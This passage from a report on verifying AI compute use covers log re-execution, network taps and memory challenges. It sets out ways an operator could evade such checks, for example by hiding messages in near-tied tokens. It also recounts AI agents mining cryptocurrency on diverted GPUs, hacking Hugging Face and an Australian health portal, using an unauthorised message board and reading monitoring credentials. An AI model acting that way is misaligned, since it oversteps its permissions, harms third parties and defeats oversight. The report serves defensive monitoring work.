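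The verifier processes prompt and answer together in a single prefill pass, which Karvonen and colleagues put at three to five times the speed of generating the answer. DeepSeek's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much compute a complete check needs. A node generates 14,800 tokens a second, so at 50 tokens a second per user it serves about 300 requests at once. If each has a history of 5,000 tokens, checking one second of one node means processing about 1.5 million tokens, which takes 0.1 accelerator-hours. Making 11,100 such checks a day would occupy 47 chips, or about 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. With histories of 50,000 tokens, as in long agent runs, the checks would occupy about 0.5 per cent.

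A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is still more than 2,000 times too high for the thousand agents. Exact re-execution could lower it. Cankaya found that inference on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results when he kept the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips the same. The exception was a routine for unpacking compressed parameters, in which parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the log needs one additional number per step. He cites a throughput loss of about 20 per cent for an earlier method that forced identical results at every batch size.

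The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and validated it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, though he had not optimised it for speed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces a GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the rounding problem by using whole numbers, which give the same result on any processor, but the paper compares the method's speed only with that of its own slower reference version.

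With an exact comparison, false mismatches should come only from hardware faults and wrongly recorded settings. It would take a long trial on a working service to find out whether the rate of false mismatches stays below 4.5 in a million. Karvonen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts per configuration.

### Tapping the network

The number of requests in a batch still comes from the operator's software. A network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable, gives the verifier a record that the operator did not write. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway through which all traffic between a cluster and the outside world has to pass. It works in four steps:

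1. The gateway overwrites unused fields in the packet headers and evens out the timing, so that neither can carry a hidden message. It then hashes the content of each group of packets.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which has no electronics, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a table that links each hash to the prompts and answers behind it.
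3. The verifier picks a hash and challenges the operator to account for it. The operator delivers the prompts and answers to a sealed facility.
4. Computers in the facility run the prompts again, rebuild the packets and check that they give the same hash.

For example, if each hash covers 150 packets with one token per packet, the first hash might cover all 120 tokens of one answer and the first 30 of another, and the operator has to reproduce both. A hidden answer that left through the gateway would also be included in a hash, even if its request had shared a batch with declared ones. To reproduce that hash, the operator would need a declared request that produces exactly the same text.

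Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens a second each would produce 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives to store it would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. They consider this an upper limit because they assume that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting.

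The largest remaining gap is that the operator could hide messages in the answers themselves. If re-execution tolerates rounding differences, the operator can encode a message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. The estimated capacity is 0.1 bits per token, or 20 megabits per second for 100,000 chips. A token carries at most about 17 bits, so the thousand agents, writing 50,000 tokens a second, produce less than 1 megabit per second, and all their output could leave the building inside other people's answers. A day's worth of strategic advice would take under half a second to send. This is a worst case in which the operator controls every answer, but it shows why exact re-execution matters to this design. Even without the rounding differences, the operator could send messages by ending answers early and blaming hardware failures. On 200,000 chips, that channel would carry about a kilobit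 a day, enough for some 70 tokens.

The tap records what leaves the cluster, not what the chips do, so it would miss hidden answers that someone reads inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues therefore say their device needs a separate check on how much computing the cluster does.

A later design by Cankaya, described in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to add that check. Cankaya argues that totals such as the share of computing spent on inference are not enough to rule out covert use, and wants evidence that identifies every pass through a model. The taps would surround groups of a few hundred chips, and each re-run would have to produce matching results on at least three computers from different suppliers. The computer doing the heavy calculation would never receive the operator's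 claimed answer, so it could not simply repeat it.

Cankaya's paper has a short section on resource accounting. Rounding depends on batch size and software, so an exact re-run can confirm both. The verifier could then simulate how busy the chips should have been and compare that with the tokens they produced. This would connect data from the taps to the resource accounting, but the paper gives no results and refers to unpublished work by others.

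The same paper calculates sample sizes for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove a computation was correct without revealing the data. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes 803 seconds on one GPU. A hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, those proofs would check one request in 1.6 million.

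This is almost the same number of checks as for the thousand agents, but the share is of requests, not machine time. A one-line question counts as much as an agent's request with 50,000 tokens of history, so 0.028 per cent of requests could be a much larger share of the computing. The sample also covers only requests that appear in the records, so it leaves out work whose results never crossed a tap.

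### Memory and timing challenges

Chips that the operator lists as idle have no log entries to re-run, so the verifier can test whether they are really free. In the memory challenge that Cankaya describes, the verifier fills a chip's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable positions. A chip that still holds all of this data has no room for a model's parameters.

The operator might keep the random data on another machine and fetch pieces when asked, so the verifier also times the replies. Reading from a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while a round trip to another server takes one to two microseconds. That difference should be measurable if the probe sits right next to the server, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Filling the memory of a whole group of machines would take tens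 of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours.

Memory challenges are less useful on a chip that serves customers, because the model is already in memory and hidden requests need only a little more for their intermediate results. The verifier would have to fill whatever memory the declared requests leave free, and that amount changes constantly.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests computing capacity instead. In one challenge, the chip has to multiply large matrices, which keeps both its arithmetic units and its memory busy. A chip that was secretly doing other work should answer late. The challenger can check the result with little computation by multiplying random combinations of rows and columns. In another challenge, the chip has to square a number repeatedly. Each step uses the result of the one before, so extra processors do not speed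 up the calculation, and a timely answer indicates that the chip worked without interruption.

An operator could pause hidden inference when a challenge arrives and resume it afterwards, losing only the time the challenge took. The hidden model would probably stay in memory during the pause, so a challenge that fills the memory would be harder to evade. Both kinds of challenge take machine time away from customers, which makes them most practical on spare chips.

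### What a company could use now

Most of this equipment exists only on paper because its designers assume two hostile states that trust none of each other's chips. A company that wants to catch its own staff can do without most of it:

| Method | What exists | Use inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Matching random slices to the log | The scheduler records and telemetry that clusters can already keep | Possible now |
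| Approximate re-execution | Open-source code, tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters | Possible now, since the company has the weights and can log the seeds |
| Exact re-execution | Laboratory tests on unmodified serving software | Possible on the company's own chips, after a trial |
| Network taps | Commercial products; the treaty gateway is only a design | Ordinary taps, run by a separate team |
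| Memory challenges | Early experiments | Perhaps on spare chips |
| Sealed facility for re-execution | A proposal | Not needed |

Ordinary taps are an established technology. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic. The treaty gateway has run only as a simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

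A company's log would have to record the machine, time, batch, seed and software version for every request. Each hour, the company would send a hash of the log to an outside auditor. A team with no access to the serving software would then choose random slices of machine time, compare the log with telemetry for those slices, re-run the logged requests and investigate any mismatches. The team would need access to customers' prompts, so a company might have software make the comparison and show staff only the mismatches.

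At a large developer, more than half of the slices would probably come from research and training rather than customer requests. If the company exempts researchers from logging their prompts, an engineer can label a covert campaign as research and every slice of it will pass the check. So the company would have to log internal use of the model too, including automated tests and the attempts that models make during training.

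If the company's leaders are hiding use, the board would need an outsider to draw the slices and receive the telemetry directly. That outsider would face some of the same trust problems that the treaty designs are meant to solve.

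## How hidden computing has come to light, and who investigates

Most of the equipment for checking machine time against a log is still untested, so past cases are the best guide to how people discover hidden computing. Public accounts of four cases are detailed enough to show how the discovery happened. Two involved cryptocurrency mining, and the other two involved AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing.

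### Mining on other people's machines

In the oldest case, a researcher used supercomputers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) at two US universities to mine bitcoin without permission. Mining means running long calculations to earn units of the currency. The NSF's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which investigates misuse of the agency's money, reported in its *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) that he used more than $150,000 worth of computer time to produce bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000. He may also have tried to hide the mining, for example by connecting to one of the machines through a mirror site in Europe.

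The inspector general learned of the mining from reports about the researcher, but does not say who first noticed it, what they saw or how long it had been going on. Since the investigators could price the computer time, the machines' usage records probably included it. If so, comparing machine hours with scheduled jobs would have shown no discrepancy, because the hours belonged to a job and only its purpose was unauthorised. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, $150,000 would buy 75,000 accelerator-hours, about 77 times the estimate for the intrusion campaign.

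In the second case, the miner was an AI agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during training, ROME diverted some of its GPUs to mining cryptocurrency, which no prompt had asked it to do. The first sign came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than from the training curves. The firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, which Alibaba Cloud hosted.

The group initially suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The group then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and training records. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs contained the commands.

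The log therefore contained the evidence, but the group needed an alert from another system to know where to look. Reconciling chip-hours would probably not have helped, because the scheduler would have counted the diverted chips as training. Power readings might have helped, since Kimpson's signature check stayed in alarm almost the entire time a chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and in Australia

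Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had already seen several signs that its agents were misbehaving. The technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
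| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software server that the agents had overloaded | Staff found that somebody had taken control of the server and shut it down; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
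| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them |

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the explanation came eight days later, 22 days after staff first traced an alert to the tests. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

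The overloaded server is the closest thing to a resource signal in these cases. Regularly comparing its traffic with what the tests required might have revealed the excess before the server failed. The companies made the final connection by comparing their separate records. They matched individual credentials rather than totals, so measurement error did not affect the result.

In the other case, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on 18 June on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by writing to a public email address. The government had not noticed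 the breach, and its investigation will also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic has carried out a similar search, and its head of safeguards says in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that the company reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no comparable breach of an Australian government website. A search of that size is good evidence, but only about use that the company recorded.

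In all four cases, something other than a resource balance gave the first signal. This is weak evidence against balances, because a balance can only reveal a case if somebody is running one, and the list would omit any campaign that left no other trace. The three AI cases also left logs or transcripts that investigators could search, so none was a clear example of unlogged inference. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) cites a loss that accounting did expose, the plutonium leak at THORP.

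### How electricity companies use a balance

Electricity companies routinely use a balance to look for theft. A feeder is a line that supplies a district, and a meter at its start records all the electricity that enters. The company subtracts what its customers' meters recorded and what the wires and transformers should have lost as heat:

**unexplained loss = feeder meter − customers' meters − estimated heat losses**

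The United States loses about 5 per cent of its electricity between power stations and customers, mostly as heat. Where theft is common, total losses can exceed 20 per cent.

Suppose a feeder supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours in a month, customers' meters record 910, and the company estimates heat losses at 50. The remaining 40 megawatt-hours could be theft. They could also come from a faulty meter, unmetered street lights, meter readings taken on different days, or a building assigned to the wrong feeder in the company's records. The company checks these other explanations first because it can do so from its office.

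If the loss remains, the company can put meters on the transformers along the feeder. If ten transformers each supply 100 megawatt-hours, a theft of 40 megawatt-hours behind one of them is 4 per cent of the feeder's supply but 40 per cent of that transformer's. Inspectors then visit the buildings served by the transformer with the loss. The balance narrows the search, but inspectors need physical evidence, such as a wire that bypasses a meter, to establish who took the electricity.

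Heat losses are the uncertain term, much like the energy per token in an AI balance. They rise with the square of the current, so a feeder that carries twice the load for half the time loses twice as much energy as one that delivers the same total at a steady load. But the feeder meter and the customers' meters both record kilowatt-hours, whereas a reviewer of AI use has to convert tokens into energy first.

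An electricity company that compares a feeder's loss with its usual level can miss theft that was already happening when it measured that level. Hidden work during calibration can distort an AI balance in the same way.

### What should follow an unexplained difference

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes a discrepancy from an anomaly. A discrepancy is an inconsistency between records, or between records and what inspectors observe. Inspectors first look for an innocent explanation. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might occur if somebody had diverted nuclear material, or that prevents the agency from concluding that nobody has. A discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counts as a possible anomaly.

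A company could adopt the same two levels for residuals, but most alarms would still be innocent. Suppose hidden work large enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection takes place on one day in 1,000, and the daily balance has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The probability that an alarm is real is:

**(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) = about 1.9 per cent**

Such a balance would produce about 18 false alarms a year. After closing the first 18 as calibration errors, staff would have good reason to expect the same of the nineteenth. If the alarm goes off on two consecutive days, as it could during two days of hidden work, the probability that hidden work is the cause rises to about 27 per cent, provided that the same calibration error did not set off both alarms.

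The alert of 27 June shows that staff can also identify the cause correctly and still misjudge its importance. OpenAI's responders linked the network scan to the right test and to the message board, but judged that the test could continue. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

A more deliberate danger is that an operator blames hidden work on a malfunction. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch does not come with a label that distinguishes cheating from a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. He takes his model of deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay when:

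**probability of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

Suppose an operator would gain 40 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught. A 95 per cent chance of detection gives an expected loss of 47.5, which is enough to deter the operator. If the operator can pass off a quarter of detected cases as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 35.6, and the operator gains more than it expects to lose. But a verifier who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false positives and agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, which should end with a finding of either error or malice. He does not specify the procedure.

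Investigators may never establish what a user intended. The bitcoin miner claimed that he had been testing the computers, although neither university had authorised any tests. NSF OIG's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) concludes that there was not enough evidence to establish criminal intent. The investigators still recommended barring him from federal funding for three years, recovering the cost of the computer time, and having the NSF take the bitcoins. Auctioning the bitcoins later returned almost $820,000 to the agency, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. An organisation can therefore impose consequences for unauthorised use without proving intent.

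For an AI company, a workable procedure might have five steps:

1. Staff preserve the meter readings, telemetry, scheduler records and log as soon as the alarm goes off.
2. They check for mistakes such as missing log files or nodes listed in the wrong group, with a deadline of perhaps two days.
3. If the residual remains, they divide the balance area to find where it arose, then compare slices of machine time there with the log and re-run the logged requests.
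4. Somebody who does not manage the machines decides whether to accept an explanation, and records the evidence for it.
5. The company applies the explanation to later balances. If it blamed an outdated estimate of chip time per token, correcting the estimate should make the residual disappear.

The last step guards against dismissing alarms too easily. If staff use the same explanation every month but it never improves the next balance, it is probably wrong. Staff should also keep a running total of the residuals they have attributed to innocent causes, since these might include a small, steady campaign of hidden use.

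### Who keeps the meter, the scheduler records and the log

This procedure fails if the person hiding the work can edit the records. Nuclear plants face the same risk. The IAEA's 2015 guide *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* lists facility managers, contractors and accounting staff among the possible insiders. Kikuchi describes separating accounting from control as an important feature of nuclear material accounting and control systems. Accounting staff determine how much material there is and where, while control staff restrict access to it and track it between measurements.

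Kikuchi doubts that background checks and requiring people to work in pairs are enough, since terrorists could threaten the family of anyone with access. He also wants frequent measurements in small balance areas. The national regulator would set in advance the smallest theft that the accounts must be able to detect and the longest acceptable delay in detecting it. A company's board could do the same, for example by requiring that the balance be able to detect a surveillance campaign of a given size within a week.

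At an AI company, different people could hold each record, and a separate reviewer could have permission to read them all but change none. Each record also gives away something that the company may want to keep confidential:

| Record | Possible custodian | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings | The data centre's owner or the electricity supplier | Total load, and perhaps when a large training run starts |
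| Scheduler records | The team that runs the cluster, with a copy held by an auditor | Which projects exist and how many chips each receives |
| Hourly token totals for each model | The team that serves customers, with a copy held by an auditor | How much customers use each product |
| Full inference log | The security team, which opens it only after an alarm or for a random check | What customers asked and what the model answered |

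The routine balance needs only the first three, none of which contains prompts. Investigating a residual may require the full log, so each false alarm can expose customers' conversations to another reader. Lowering the alarm threshold to find smaller campaigns therefore reduces customers' privacy and takes more staff time.

This division protects against hidden use by an employee, or by a faction that controls one or two of the teams. A chief executive can give orders to every team, so protecting against one would require the board to receive the outside copies directly and to have the power to hire and dismiss the auditor.

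Separate teams are also not enough if their systems share passwords or administrators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective and assumes that models may try to attack the controls. The meter's records should therefore be stored on a system that is inaccessible from the cluster the meter measures.

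For two states that distrust each other, Cankaya proposes stricter limits. Confidential data would never leave the monitored building, even encrypted, and the verifier would receive only the answers both sides had agreed to disclose. He expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on keeping the cost below 10 per cent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent.

### Who investigates, and what obliges them

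In the mining case, each of the two universities reported on the misuse of its own machines, and then an inspector general with authority over the funding took up the case. The group that trained ROME investigated itself. OpenAI led its own investigation and engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the main findings. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, for an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour.

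OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to limit that analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period leaves out the alert of 27 June, the server failure and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. METR and Redwood could therefore study how the agents worked together, but OpenAI was left to examine why staff had not reacted sooner. It says it is reviewing its response processes separately. An outside investigator of an unexplained residual would need to choose the period to examine, because hidden work may have begun long before the first alarm.

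Australia has set up a government task force, and a parliamentary inquiry has questioned OpenAI in public. At the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised that the company would immediately notify those affected, even before it fully understood what had happened. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time while they train, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this had allowed the company to report a later hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

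These measures concern how agents behave and how quickly OpenAI reports it. They would not reveal a second copy of a model running outside the monitored systems. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure of incidents. Such a rule would speed up notification, but a company can report only the incidents it has discovered.

Rules about computing and energy can also omit the data needed for a reconciliation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A regulator could not use those figures to check one month's inference log, because the check would require metered use for the same machines and month.

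Nuclear accounting has a firmer legal basis. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all member states to maintain effective measures to account for and secure nuclear material. The IAEA's guide on using those accounts to guard against insider threats is voluntary, but it builds on records that plants already have to keep. An equivalent duty for AI companies would have to specify which records to keep, what period each balance covers, how large a residual triggers an investigation, and who receives the result.
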